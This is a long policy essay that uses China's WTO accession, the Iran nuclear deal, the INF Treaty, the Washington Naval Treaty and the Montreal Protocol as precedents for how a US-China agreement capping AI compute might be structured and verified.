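Section 15 mattered most to exporters. A company dumps a product when it sells it abroad for less than at home, and the importing country may charge an extra duty to cover the difference. Suppose a Chinese bicycle sells for $90 in China and $100 in the United States. The company isn't dumping by the ordinary test, but section 15 let American officials ignore the Chinese price and estimate the cost of making the bicycle in a market economy, such as India. If they arrived at $150, they could add a duty of 50 percent. The Chinese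 company could prevent this only by showing that its industry operated under market conditions.

Section 16 made it easier to block Chinese goods. Under the WTO's usual safeguard rules, a country must show that imports are causing "serious injury" to its producers, and must normally restrict imports from all countries. For Chinese goods alone, the lower standard of "material injury" was enough. China also had to wait two or three years before it could retaliate. The United States imposed restrictions under this rule only once, in 2009, when President Obama put a 35 percent tariff on Chinese tires.

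### Zhu Rongji's failed visit

China first applied to join the WTO's predecessor in 1986. In April 1999 its premier, Zhu Rongji, flew to Washington hoping to finish the negotiations. He offered lower tariffs, wider access to China's telecommunications, banking and insurance markets, and an end to barriers against American beef, wheat and citrus.

President Clinton's foreign policy advisers wanted to accept Zhu's offer. According to *China and the WTO* (Fewsmith, 1999), his domestic advisers feared that Congress would reject any deal without more protection for American unions and industries. Clinton sided with the domestic advisers and asked for longer limits on Chinese textiles and stronger assurances against import surges, but Zhu refused. Time's Beijing bureau chief judged that the two sides were "95 percent in agreement" in the magazine's article *Politics, Not Economics, Sinks a WTO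 Deal With China*.

The US Trade Representative's office then posted a 17-page list of China's concessions online. Fewsmith thinks the office wanted to win over American companies and stop China from backtracking. But Zhu's opponents in China could now also see exactly what he had offered. According to *Behind China's World Trade Organization agreement with the USA* (Lai, 2001), six ministries demanded to know who had approved the concessions and why nobody had consulted them. Critics on the internet called Zhu a traitor. Others called his offer the "new 21 demands", after the terms Japan had used to try to dominate China in 1915.

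In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Protesters stoned the US embassy in Beijing, and the trade talks stopped for four months. President Jiang Zemin told an internal meeting that China had waited 13 years to join and could wait another 13.

Jiang nevertheless protected the deal. He reportedly told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that Zhu had conceded as much as its instructions allowed but no more. The details of these meetings are uncertain because Fewsmith relied on anonymous interviews and Lai largely on press reports, but both agree that Jiang backed accession throughout. He and Zhu kept the decision within a small circle, and the leadership told the media to avoid sensational coverage. Lai concludes that the opposition delayed the talks but could not stop them. Despite charges of national betrayal,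 Chinese leaders signed a deal that they thought was good for China.

### What Washington gave in return

The two governments reached agreement in Beijing on November 15, 1999, after six days of talks that nearly collapsed twice. China opened its financial and telecommunications markets further. Washington accepted China's claim to be a developing country and let the Chinese state keep its monopoly on fertilizer sales. Washington had wanted foreign investors to be allowed control of Chinese telecommunications and insurance companies, but settled for stakes of 49 to 50 percent. It also agreed to end textile quotas in 2005 instead of 2010, in exchange for temporary safeguards against surges of Chinese textiles.

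Fewsmith judged the November agreement about as strong as the one Clinton had turned down in April. If he was right, the United States gained very little from the seven months of crisis in between.

The biggest American concession was permanent normal trade relations. The United States had charged ordinary tariff rates on Chinese goods since 1980, but the president had to renew them every year, and Congress could try to overturn his decision. Without renewal, the average American tariff on Chinese goods would have risen from about 4 percent to about 37 percent. Congress voted in 2000 to make the ordinary rates permanent once China joined the WTO.

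Although the law did not cut tariffs, it made a factory in China a safer investment, because its owner no longer had to worry about losing the American market in Washington's annual review. Lai lists escaping that review among the main reasons Chinese leaders wanted the agreement.

### Why the leadership accepted

China needed new sources of growth after the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Its exports in the first nine months of 1999 were only about 2 percent higher than a year earlier, and foreign investment was down by a tenth. WTO membership would entitle Chinese exporters to the ordinary tariff rates of well over a hundred other economies.

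Membership would also give Chinese exporters some protection from discrimination they already faced. By the end of 1998, 23 countries had opened 327 anti-dumping cases against Chinese goods, often under tougher standards than the WTO allowed between members. As an outsider, China could not challenge these cases before a WTO panel. Section 15 let other members go on disregarding Chinese prices for another 15 years, but China could not have stopped them by staying out.

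Zhu also wanted help against opponents of reform at home. State-owned companies were defending their monopolies, and officials profited from protecting them. Cao Jianming, a legal scholar who advised the government on the costs and benefits of joining, argued that competition would force weak industries to improve. He pointed to Chinese television makers, which had lost most of their home market to foreign brands and then won it back within a few years. Zhu therefore had his own reasons to make many of the changes that China promised Washington.

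The multilateral setting made the terms easier to defend. China had settled with 12 other WTO members before it settled with the United States, and membership would give it a say in writing new trade rules. Jiang could present accession as proof that China had become a great power. He also wanted to ensure Taiwan did not join first.

Waiting seemed likely to bring worse terms. Zhu reportedly warned Jiang that if China failed to join within a year, it would have to concede much more the next time.

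The end dates probably helped too, although Lai does not list them among the leaders' reasons. A government that expected its economy to grow quickly could tolerate harsh terms that would expire when it was much stronger.

### The rare earths case

Paragraph 11.3 had no end date, and because of it China lost a case about rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. At the time, China mined more than 90 percent of the world's supply and limited exports. The United States filed the WTO case, DS431, in March 2012, and the European Union and Japan brought parallel cases.

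China defended its export taxes as a way to protect health from mining pollution. General exceptions in WTO rules normally let a country break a trade commitment for such a reason. But in an earlier case over other raw materials, judges had decided that these exceptions did not apply to paragraph 11.3. They relied on a small difference in wording, as the American Society of International Law explains in *WTO Law and the Right to Regulate*. Another paragraph of the Protocol preserves China's "right to regulate trade", but 11.3 has no such phrase.

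The panel in the rare earths case followed that ruling in 2014. One panelist disagreed, arguing that China had kept its right to the exceptions because it had never explicitly given it up, according to Third World Network. InforMEA's *China — Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum* (2014) notes that the panel also rejected China's claim that its export quotas conserved a scarce resource, and that China did not appeal that overall finding. China lost its narrower appeal that August. It said it "strongly regrets" the result, according to the South China Morning Post's *China loses appeal against WTO ruling on curbs on trade*, but it removed the quotas and taxes in 2015.

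China obeyed a ruling that most WTO members would never have faced, since they remain free to tax their exports. This is some evidence that Beijing would keep an unequal bargain. But China kept its hold on the rare earth supply after complying. When it restricted exports again in 2025, during the tariff fight with Trump, it used licenses and cited national security.

### The section 15 dispute

The main anti-dumping clause expired on December 11, 2016. China expected other members to start using Chinese prices, but several refused. On December 12, China brought a complaint against the European Union, DS516.

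Under the Protocol, one subparagraph of section 15 expires after 15 years, but the text doesn't specify what replaces it. China argued that members now had to treat China like any other member. The United States, which supported the Europeans, replied that members had always had the right to reject prices not set by markets, with or without section 15 (US Trade Representative, *U.S. Third Party Executive Summary*, 2018). Robert Lighthizer, Trump's trade representative at the time, called the dispute the "most serious litigation matter" at the WTO (Gao and Zhou, *The End of the WTO and the Last Case*, 2019).

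In June 2019 China asked the panel to suspend its work. Trade officials told reporters that a confidential draft ruling had gone heavily against China, according to *China NME case suspended* (2019). China let the case lapse a year later, so the WTO never published a ruling, and the United States continued to treat China as a non-market economy. Chinese leaders had thought this concession was temporary, but it lasted as long as other governments wanted it to.

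### Was admitting China a mistake?

The US government also came to regret the bargain. In January 2018 the Trade Representative's office told Congress that "the United States erred in supporting China's entry into the WTO" because the terms had failed to make China open its markets fully. Hong Xiaodong, a Chinese Commerce Ministry official, replied that the US was judging China by American laws instead of the WTO's. He added that the office's 15 previous reports had been positive about accession, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Commerce Ministry Condemns US Report on China WTO Compliance*.

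Later that year Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods under other American laws, leaving permanent normal trade relations in place. A WTO panel ruled in 2020 that the tariffs broke WTO rules. The United States appealed to a court that could no longer hear cases because Washington had blocked the appointment of its judges. China's access to the American market was less secure than it had looked in 2000.

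Some of the American regret concerns promises that were hard to measure, such as how market-oriented China's economy would be. Compliance with a compute deal would be easier to measure because inspectors can count chips. But American officials who believe that China outgrew its WTO terms will worry that it could outgrow a compute deal too.

### How well does the comparison fit a compute cap?

The WTO terms discriminated against China. Other members could tax some Chinese exports unfairly, but the Protocol did not limit how many factories China could build. By 2009, China was the world's largest exporter of goods. A compute cap would limit China's capacity in an industry that Beijing regards as vital to its security.

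A compute cap would also add a new restriction, whereas section 15 mostly continued one that China already faced. Outside the WTO, China faced the same discrimination with fewer rights. Without a compute deal, it faces export controls but is free to build as many data centers as its chip supply allows. Zhu also believed that China would have to concede more if it waited, but today Chinese chips are improving and Trump talks of selling China better American chips within a few years.

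China is also far stronger now than in 2001, when its economy was about an eighth the size of America's at market exchange rates and it accounted for about 4 percent of world trade in goods. Its economy is now nearly two-thirds the size of America's, and its rare earth controls helped bring the United States into negotiations in 2025. Chinese leaders therefore have less reason to accept unequal terms than they did in 2001.

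American negotiators could still apply a lesson from the WTO deal. Chinese leaders valued permanent trade status because it ended the annual risk of losing normal trade terms, and chip licenses that a president can cancel carry the same kind of risk. A law that guaranteed chip supply for several years would be worth much more to Beijing than the same number of chips under ordinary licenses.

An end date would also help, but 12 or 15 years would be far too long. At the recent pace of 2.6-fold a year, the world's AI computing power would grow almost 18-fold in three years, so a fixed ceiling on Chinese compute could become severe even under a short agreement. After the section 15 dispute, Beijing would also want the text to state plainly that its compute would be unrestricted once the limit expired and that Washington could not reimpose the limit under another name.

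## What happened when Iran accepted verified limits for sanctions relief?

Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear program in 2015 and got relief from economic sanctions in return. Inspectors repeatedly found that it was complying with the main limits, but Trump pulled the United States out of the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran then exceeded one limit after another, and by 2026 the two countries were at war. The deal is the closest precedent for one-sided compute limits, because only Iran accepted restrictions, and an American president could cancel the relief it received. China is much better placed than Iran was to refuse such a deal, or to retaliate if the United States broke it.

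### The limits on Iran

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Most power plants need fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and a nuclear weapon needs about 90 percent. Countries enrich uranium, which means raising this share, by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges.

Iran negotiated the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (JCPOA) with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. They completed it in Vienna on July 14, 2015.

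| Subject | What Iran accepted | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | No more than 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | No more than 300 kg | 15 years |
| Centrifuges at Natanz, the main enrichment plant | No more than 5,060 | 10 years |
| Fordow, an underground plant | No uranium enrichment | 15 years |
| Centrifuge parts | Monitoring of rotor tubes and bellows | 20 years |
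| Uranium ore concentrate | Monitoring of all production | 25 years |

Iran had to shrink its uranium stock, which was about 10,000 kg, and cut its installed centrifuges by two-thirds, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that supported the deal. Iran also had to remove the core vessel of an unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have made plutonium for weapons, and fill its openings with concrete.

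The ceiling on centrifuges limited Iran's capacity, much as a compute cap would limit China's, and the ceiling on enrichment limited how Iran could use that capacity, as a training threshold would. Because centrifuges differ in quality, negotiators let Iran enrich only with the IR-1, its oldest model, and restricted tests of better ones, rather than agreeing on a table for converting between models. Beijing would probably object to a similar rule for chips and to the limits on chip research in MIRI's draft.

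### Inspectors and the 24-day rule

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, could visit Natanz every day. Iran agreed to admit up to 150 designated inspectors and to let them use electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. The agency also tracked uranium from the ore plants onward, so Iran would have needed both a secret source of uranium and a secret enrichment plant to build a secret bomb program.

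If inspectors suspected activity at an undeclared site, Iran had 14 days to satisfy them. A Joint Commission of the eight participants then had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it. Five votes were enough, so the United States, the three European countries and the EU could together overrule Iran, Russia and China. A commission with only American and Chinese members would have no such majority. A 24-day wait would also be riskier with chips, because a company could remove its servers and leave an empty room, whereas uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find long afterward.

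### Relief after verification

Iran had to act before it received sanctions relief. After the UN Security Council endorsed the deal on July 20, 2015, the participants had 90 days to prepare before it took effect in October. Iran then removed centrifuges, sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia and disabled the Arak reactor vessel. On January 16, 2016, the IAEA confirmed these steps, and the United States, the EU and the UN lifted sanctions the same day.

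The United States provided relief mainly by letting foreign companies trade with Iran without punishment. President Obama signed waivers that suspended the sanctions, but the sanctions laws stayed in place. His administration promised only that the United States would seek their repeal in October 2023, eight years after the deal took effect.

The participants also wrote a snapback clause to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated. A government with a complaint would take it to the Joint Commission, where the review could last up to 35 days. If the government was still dissatisfied, it could notify the Security Council. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief.

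Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions on Iran, but snapback let the United States, Britain or France restore sanctions by vetoing continued relief. Iran had no comparable way to force the others to keep their promises. It could only stop keeping its own, and the text twice records its warning that it would do so if sanctions returned.

### Why Obama did not ask the Senate

The State Department told Representative Mike Pompeo in 2015 that the JCPOA "is not a treaty or an executive agreement, and is not a signed document". It was a political commitment that bound no one under international law. *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment* (Weybrecht, 2015) explains that Obama did not need new legislation because existing laws let him waive the sanctions. The next president could use the same discretion to restore them. The Security Council resolution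 bound governments, but it didn't require the United States to lift its own sanctions.

Two-thirds of the senators voting would have had to support a treaty, and Republicans held 54 of the 100 seats and overwhelmingly opposed the deal. That July, Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee that getting a treaty through the Senate had become impossible.

In May 2015, Congress had given itself a weaker check than a treaty vote. The *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* barred the president from waiving sanctions while lawmakers reviewed the deal. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* explains that they had 60 days because Obama submitted the deal in the summer. They could pass a resolution of disapproval, but Obama could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. The deal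 could therefore survive with the support of 34 senators, while a treaty might have needed 67. In September, 42 senators kept the resolution from reaching a final vote.

This route let the deal take effect but also made it easy to abandon. In spring 2018, the American diplomat discussing the deal's future with European governments called it "a political commitment by an administration that's no longer in office", according to The Algemeiner's *US Diplomat Leading Negotiations With Europe on Future of Iran Deal*.

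*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019), a George Mason University paper, argues that Obama's decision to avoid a treaty contributed to the American withdrawal. That is probably right politically, since Trump would have found it harder to abandon a deal that many Republicans had voted for. But Obama did not have the votes for a treaty in 2015, and a treaty might not have stopped Trump either. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. A law to secure China's chip supply would therefore have to take away the president's power to refuse export licenses, because a president who was only permitted to grant them could stop doing so, as Trump ended Iran's sanctions relief.

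### From withdrawal to snapback

By May 2018 Iran had kept to the main limits for more than two years, although it had briefly exceeded its allowance of heavy water, a material for reactors like Arak, twice in 2016. Trump objected mostly that the deal's limits would expire and that it didn't restrict Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. On May 8 he signed an order to restore the sanctions, and all of them were back by November.

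European governments wanted to stay in the deal, but their companies left Iran because they feared losing access to American banks and customers. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to less than half a million by mid-2019.

Iran waited a year before responding to the US withdrawal. In July 2019 it exceeded the deal's 300 kg limit on enriched uranium and then its 3.67 percent limit on enrichment, and in January 2020 it said it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuges. It reached 20 percent enrichment in January 2021, then cut back inspectors' access, and reached 60 percent that April. When President Biden tried to revive the deal, Iranian negotiators asked him to guarantee that no later president would withdraw, but he had no legal means to do so.

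The United States had also tried to use snapback after leaving the deal. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), it called the JCPOA a "non-binding political arrangement" but claimed a "fixed right" to trigger snapback under the Security Council resolution. The other major powers replied that a country outside the deal had no such right, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). The UN did not restore the sanctions.

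On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its basic duties to inspectors. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on June 22.

Britain, France and Germany then triggered the snapback clause on August 28. They were running out of time, since it was due to expire on October 18 (Security Council Report, 2025). Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, but the Security Council rejected it on September 26 (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025). The old sanctions returned within two days.

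The clause worked as intended, but it could not make other governments enforce the sanctions. Iran announced in October that it would no longer carry out any of its commitments under the deal, and said the UN restrictions had expired. Iran International reported that Russia and China supported Iran's position.

### The war and the missing uranium

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The two sides reached a ceasefire in April and a memorandum of understanding in June, which soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). In early December, the US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports, and ships in the strait were still coming under attack. Iran says it will not reopen the strait until Washington meets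 seven conditions. Trump says he no longer needs a deal to end the war, CBS News' *Live Updates* reports.

Inspectors have not visited the bombed sites since June 2025. They can't say where Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium is, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA estimates that, with further enrichment, the uranium could be enough for as many as ten nuclear weapons, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

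In November, a Saudi channel reported a proposal that would again let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67 percent. Iran would dilute its more enriched uranium and readmit inspectors in return for $6 billion to $9 billion of its frozen funds and an end to the blockade (Weiss 2026, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*). Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026) reports that Iran's Foreign Ministry denied within days that it was discussing nuclear terms. Iranian officials also refuse to send enriched uranium abroad, although Iran did so in 2015.

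Iran now distrusts the inspections themselves. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks, and it suspects that the IAEA wants to see the bombed sites to learn how well American weapons worked. An American attack on Chinese data centers is far less likely, because China has nuclear weapons. But a list of the chips' locations and power supplies would also help someone planning sabotage or a cyberattack, and Beijing could not take it back if the deal collapsed.

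### Who would be exposed in a chip deal?

Trump ended American sanctions relief with one signature, but Iran needed longer to undo its concessions. It could take centrifuges out of storage within months, but it had to enrich new uranium to replace what it had sent abroad, and the Arak reactor vessel was beyond repair. Even so, within three years of the American withdrawal, Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, three times its highest level before the deal.

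Washington would be giving up something more durable in a chip deal.

| Part of the deal | How quickly could a government reverse it? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already in China | The United States could not | Several years of use |
| Future chip deliveries | Within days | Nothing |
| Access to rented chips abroad | Within days or weeks | Models already trained |
| Data centers China did not build | A year or more | A delay |
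| Chip factories China did not build | Several years | Dependence on imports |

Washington would therefore take the greater risk at first, and China later. In the earlier hypothetical example, China starts with 2 million H100-equivalents, imports 1 million and accepts a cap of 4 million. If China left the deal right after the delivery, it would keep 3 million, 50% more than it would have had without a deal.

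If Washington instead canceled the deal in year 3, China would have 4 million H100-equivalents, still more than the 3.5 million it would have built alone. But without a deal, it would have passed 4 million a few months later. If Washington canceled in year 5, China would have 4 million instead of the 6 million it would have built alone. In the example, Chinese factories would have been adding about 1.25 million a year by then. At that pace, China would need more than a year and a half to make up the difference, and longer if the cap had discouraged its chipmakers from expanding.

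The JCPOA contains a way to reduce the early risk. Iran's research reactor in Tehran needs fuel enriched to nearly 20 percent. If Iran could not buy the material commercially, the other participants would supply it in batches of about 5 kg, sending each new batch only after inspectors had confirmed that Iran had turned the last one into fuel or medical targets. Washington could similarly send chips in batches and check where each batch had gone before sending the next.

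Delivering chips in small batches would protect Washington but leave China waiting for most of its relief, as Iran was when Trump withdrew. To protect China as well, the negotiators could make the cap lapse automatically if deliveries stopped for a set period, such as 90 days. Iran was free to stop complying once the sanctions returned, but the others still treated its response as a breach and eventually used it to trigger snapback. An automatic clause would at least settle in advance whether China was entitled to build again, though it would not make up for the factories China had gone without.

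### How China differs from Iran

Iran had promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. From 2006, the Security Council also ordered it to stop enriching uranium, and China voted for the sanctions that followed. The JCPOA let Iran continue some of this enrichment, so Iranian leaders could present the deal as a gain. China has never promised to limit its compute, and no UN body has ordered it to.

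There are no UN sanctions on Chinese AI to restore, and China could veto any that the United States proposed. Snapback in a chip deal would therefore mean restoring American export controls, plus any that allied suppliers agreed to. These would hurt China less than the oil and banking sanctions hurt Iran, because China makes many of its own chips, while Iran could not replace its lost customers.

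China could also retaliate quickly. Iran had little to threaten Washington with in 2018 except its nuclear program, and it began closing the Strait of Hormuz only after the 2026 war had started. A president who canceled chip licenses would have to expect China to restrict rare earth magnets again, as it did in 2025. That threat gives China some of the protection that the JCPOA did not give Iran, but only as long as American manufacturers depend on Chinese magnets, and they are looking for other suppliers.

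China knows this history well because it was a party to the deal. It sat on the Joint Commission and helped lead the redesign of the Arak reactor. According to the United Nations record, when the Security Council voted on snapback in September 2025, China's representative said that American "maximum pressure" had denied Iran the promised economic benefits and "left Iran with no choice" but to reduce its compliance. He was defending a partner, and he left out Iran's own decision to enrich uranium far beyond any civilian need. But he was right that the United States had withdrawn first, while Iran was still within the main limits. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask Trump for a guarantee that the United States would not withdraw from a new deal, which Biden could not give Iran.

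## Can equal terms carry unequal burdens?

Two countries can accept the same rule and give up very different amounts. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the same kinds of missile for both sides, but the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846.

An agreement has equal terms if it gives each country the same duties and rights. Its burden on a country is what that country gives up compared with having no agreement. Beijing would find equal terms easier to accept. But the simplest equal rule for compute, the same ceiling for each country, would burden the United States far more than China.

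### The same missile ban for both sides

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could hit targets throughout Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles there starting in 1983 and to offer Moscow talks in the meantime. The United States demanded "equality both in limits and rights", according to the U.S. Department of Defense.

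In 1981 President Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both give up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The terms of this "zero option" were equal, but the Soviet missiles already existed and the American ones were only planned. The Soviet Union refused and walked out of the talks in November 1983 as the American missiles arrived, but it accepted a similar ban four years later.

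In an interview published by the Gorbachev Foundation (2012), Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader who signed the treaty, called the Soviet deployment of SS-20 missiles a mistake. It had let the United States install Pershing II missiles within five minutes' flight of Moscow, which he said was "like holding a gun to our head". The SS-20 could reach Alaska but not Washington. Moscow therefore gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and even more warheads, to remove the weapons it feared most.

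The Soviet military also had to sacrifice some of its most advanced systems, especially the Oka missile, according to Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. Soviet officers put the Oka's range at 400 km, below the treaty's minimum of 500 km, but Gorbachev gave it up anyway.

Moscow wanted the treaty to cover the American warheads on 72 West German missiles, while Washington insisted that it apply only to the two superpowers. The two governments kept the issue out of the treaty, and West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Kohl, instead promised to dismantle the missiles if the superpowers scrapped theirs.

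Both countries had the same inspection rights. Soviet inspectors watched American missiles being destroyed in Texas, and American inspectors watched the destruction of Soviet ones (Federation of American Scientists). Each side also monitored a former missile factory on the other's territory, at Magna in Utah and Votkinsk in Russia. The American mission at Votkinsk lasted 13 years, according to The Moscow Times (2012). Documents released by the National Security Archive (2019) show that most proposals for even more intrusive inspections came from the Soviets.

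The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 on May 27, 1988. Four Republicans and one Democrat voted against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies INF; Dole and Byrd to Fly to Moscow*. Senators could defend the treaty because its terms were equal and the Soviet Union had to destroy more. It also satisfied the Jackson amendment of 1972, in which Congress had asked that arms treaties not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. An equal compute ceiling would also set equal terms, but the United States would have to make the larger cut.

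Equal terms did not make the treaty permanent. In 2014, more than a decade after the factory inspections ended, the United States accused Russia of breaking the ban with a new cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew on August 2, 2019.

### Why China stayed out

The United States and Russia invited other countries to join the ban in 2007. German Chancellor Angela Merkel appealed directly to China in February 2019, as the treaty was collapsing, and Yang Jiechi, then China's most senior diplomat, refused. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of the missiles in China's land-based force would have violated the treaty if China had been a member.

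The same ban would have burdened the United States much less. It did not apply to missiles launched from ships or aircraft, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* notes, and American forces in Asia relied on those. China also had little to gain by joining, since the treaty already barred the United States from deploying land-based missiles of this range in Asia.

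That changed when the United States left the INF Treaty. Hiim and Trøan report that Chinese officials thought the charge of Russian cheating was a pretext and that Washington wanted to be free to deploy new weapons in Europe and Asia. Chinese observers worry about American ground-launched missiles in East Asia, so Washington now has something to offer in return for Chinese limits, as it did with Moscow after 1983.

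### One ceiling or one training threshold?

China trails the United States on compute, roughly as the United States trailed the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles in 1981. If Beijing proposed the same ceiling for both countries, it would be offering to forgo chips it does not yet have, while American companies would have to remove chips they already use.

A ceiling costs a country whatever it would otherwise have had above that level:

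burden = max(0, compute without a deal − ceiling).

In the earlier example, the United States would grow to 20 million H100-equivalents without a deal and China to 3 million. Under a shared ceiling of 5 million, the United States would give up 15 million and China none. Under a ceiling of 2 million, the United States would give up 18 million and China 1 million. At any ceiling that restricts both countries, the United States gives up 17 million more than China, which is the difference between what they would have had without a deal. An equal ceiling would burden China more only if China were on course to overtake the United States.

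Moscow accepted the larger cut because the deal also removed the Pershing IIs. In this example, a ceiling of 5 million would not remove any Chinese chips. Washington would have a comparable reason to accept the ceiling only if it feared future Chinese growth, or advanced AI in general, more than it valued its lead.

A very high training threshold would restrict only American companies, but a lower one can shift the burden to China. Suppose both governments ban new training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and an American company already has a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the agreement lets companies keep existing models, as MIRI's draft would, the American company can keep using its model, but no Chinese company may train a model with as much compute to match it.

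Chinese developers would have to wait for better algorithms to cut the compute needed to a fifth. If that requirement halves every eight months, the wait would be

8 × log₂ 5 ≈ 19 months.

American officials have usually estimated that Chinese models are three to eight months behind American ones, so this equal rule could more than double the gap, though distillation might shorten it. Once algorithms had improved enough, companies in both countries could train equally good models under the threshold, but the United States would still have more chips to run them. The INF Treaty similarly left the United States free to use its strength at sea and in the air.

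Beijing could reduce this burden by asking that the threshold also apply to the use of existing models. American companies would then have to withdraw products customers already paid for, and inspectors would need to know which models each data center was running. It would be less disruptive to let Chinese companies train a limited number of models, up to the size of the largest American one, before the common threshold applied to them.

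### The 5:5:3 naval ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set openly unequal limits on the main battleship fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan, in a ratio of 5:5:3. Britain and the United States could each have about 500,000 tons and Japan about 300,000. Japan had asked for 10:10:7, which would have given it another 50,000 tons, less than the weight of two of the largest battleships the treaty allowed. The Americans and British argued that they needed higher limits because their navies had to operate in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

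In return, Japan got Article XIX, which stopped the three countries from further fortifying many of their Pacific islands, including American Guam and the Philippines. Without stronger bases there, the US Navy would have struggled to fight near Japan at the start of a war. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that Japan thus gained naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. It adds that US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes gave up little, because he expected Congress to refuse to pay for large bases there anyway.

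According to the historian Tadashi Nakatani, Japan's chief delegate, Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, also wanted good relations with the United States and a navy Japan could afford. Kato silenced the naval officers who protested, but their resentment outlasted him. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) describes growing opposition within the Naval General Staff, which led to a violent clash within the navy over another treaty in 1930. That treaty extended limits to cruisers and other smaller warships, which the powers had raced to build because the 1922 tonnage ratios did not cover them.

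By 1934 Japan wanted the same maximum for the American, British and Japanese navies. One of its negotiators, Matsudaira Tsuneo, told the British that Japan would never build up to this "common upper limit". The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister’s Office* (1934), the American minutes of a meeting with the British, records his view that accepting parity in principle would make a "tremendous difference in Japan". The American delegation wanted the Japanese to go home "with nothing in their pockets", because it feared that any concession would look like a victory for the militarists.

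Japan gave notice on December 29 that it would leave the treaty, which remained in force until the end of 1936. The U.S. State Department's response, *Statement by the Secretary of State, December 29, 1934*, defended "equality of security" and rejected the idea that every country should have equal armaments. A Japanese Foreign Office spokesman told reporters that "no Japanese government could last one day" if it compromised on leaving, Time reported.

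The unequal ratio gave the treaty's opponents a grievance, but a common limit would probably not have satisfied them for long. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and wanted more freedom to use force in Asia. Matsudaira also doubted that his government would accept a binding limit on its building program, even though he said Japan would not use its full allowance.

A 5-to-1 compute ratio would have the same political weakness, and it would be harder to compensate China for it. Japan could accept fewer battleships partly because distance and weak American bases made its fleet more useful near home. But American data centers can help plan a cyberattack on China from anywhere. Washington could promise not to use AI for such attacks, but China could not check that promise as easily as Japan could check whether the Americans were fortifying Guam. Chips and an early end date would be more reliable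 compensation than such a promise.

### The same duties on different dates

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It required both developed and developing countries to eventually phase out these chemicals, but gave developing countries about ten extra years. Diplomats call this principle "common but differentiated responsibilities".

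Delay alone did not satisfy China. In *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Zhao and Ortolano trace a dispute among its ministries. The State Planning Commission thought that China lacked the money and technology to replace CFCs, and feared for economic growth. The chemical ministry worried that new factories would close. The ministry responsible for refrigerators wanted to join, because members of the protocol would otherwise stop buying Chinese refrigerators that contained CFCs.

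The ministries agreed not to sign until the protocol guaranteed financial and technical help. China had bargaining power because it was the largest producer and user of these chemicals in the developing world, and its output could grow quickly. China proposed an international fund in 1989 and joined India in lobbying for one.

Governments created the fund in London in June 1990. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). India's delegate said the original text had discriminated against developing countries but the amended one met many of their concerns. China's delegate promised to recommend ratification, and China ratified the amended protocol a year later. Hansard (1991) records that the members had by then agreed to enlarge the fund to $200 million.

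The delay gave China room to grow. Developed countries had largely stopped using CFCs by 1996, while Chinese industry kept expanding. In 1997 China accounted for 34 percent of the world's remaining production of ozone-depleting chemicals. It phased out CFCs by 2010, the deadline for developing countries.

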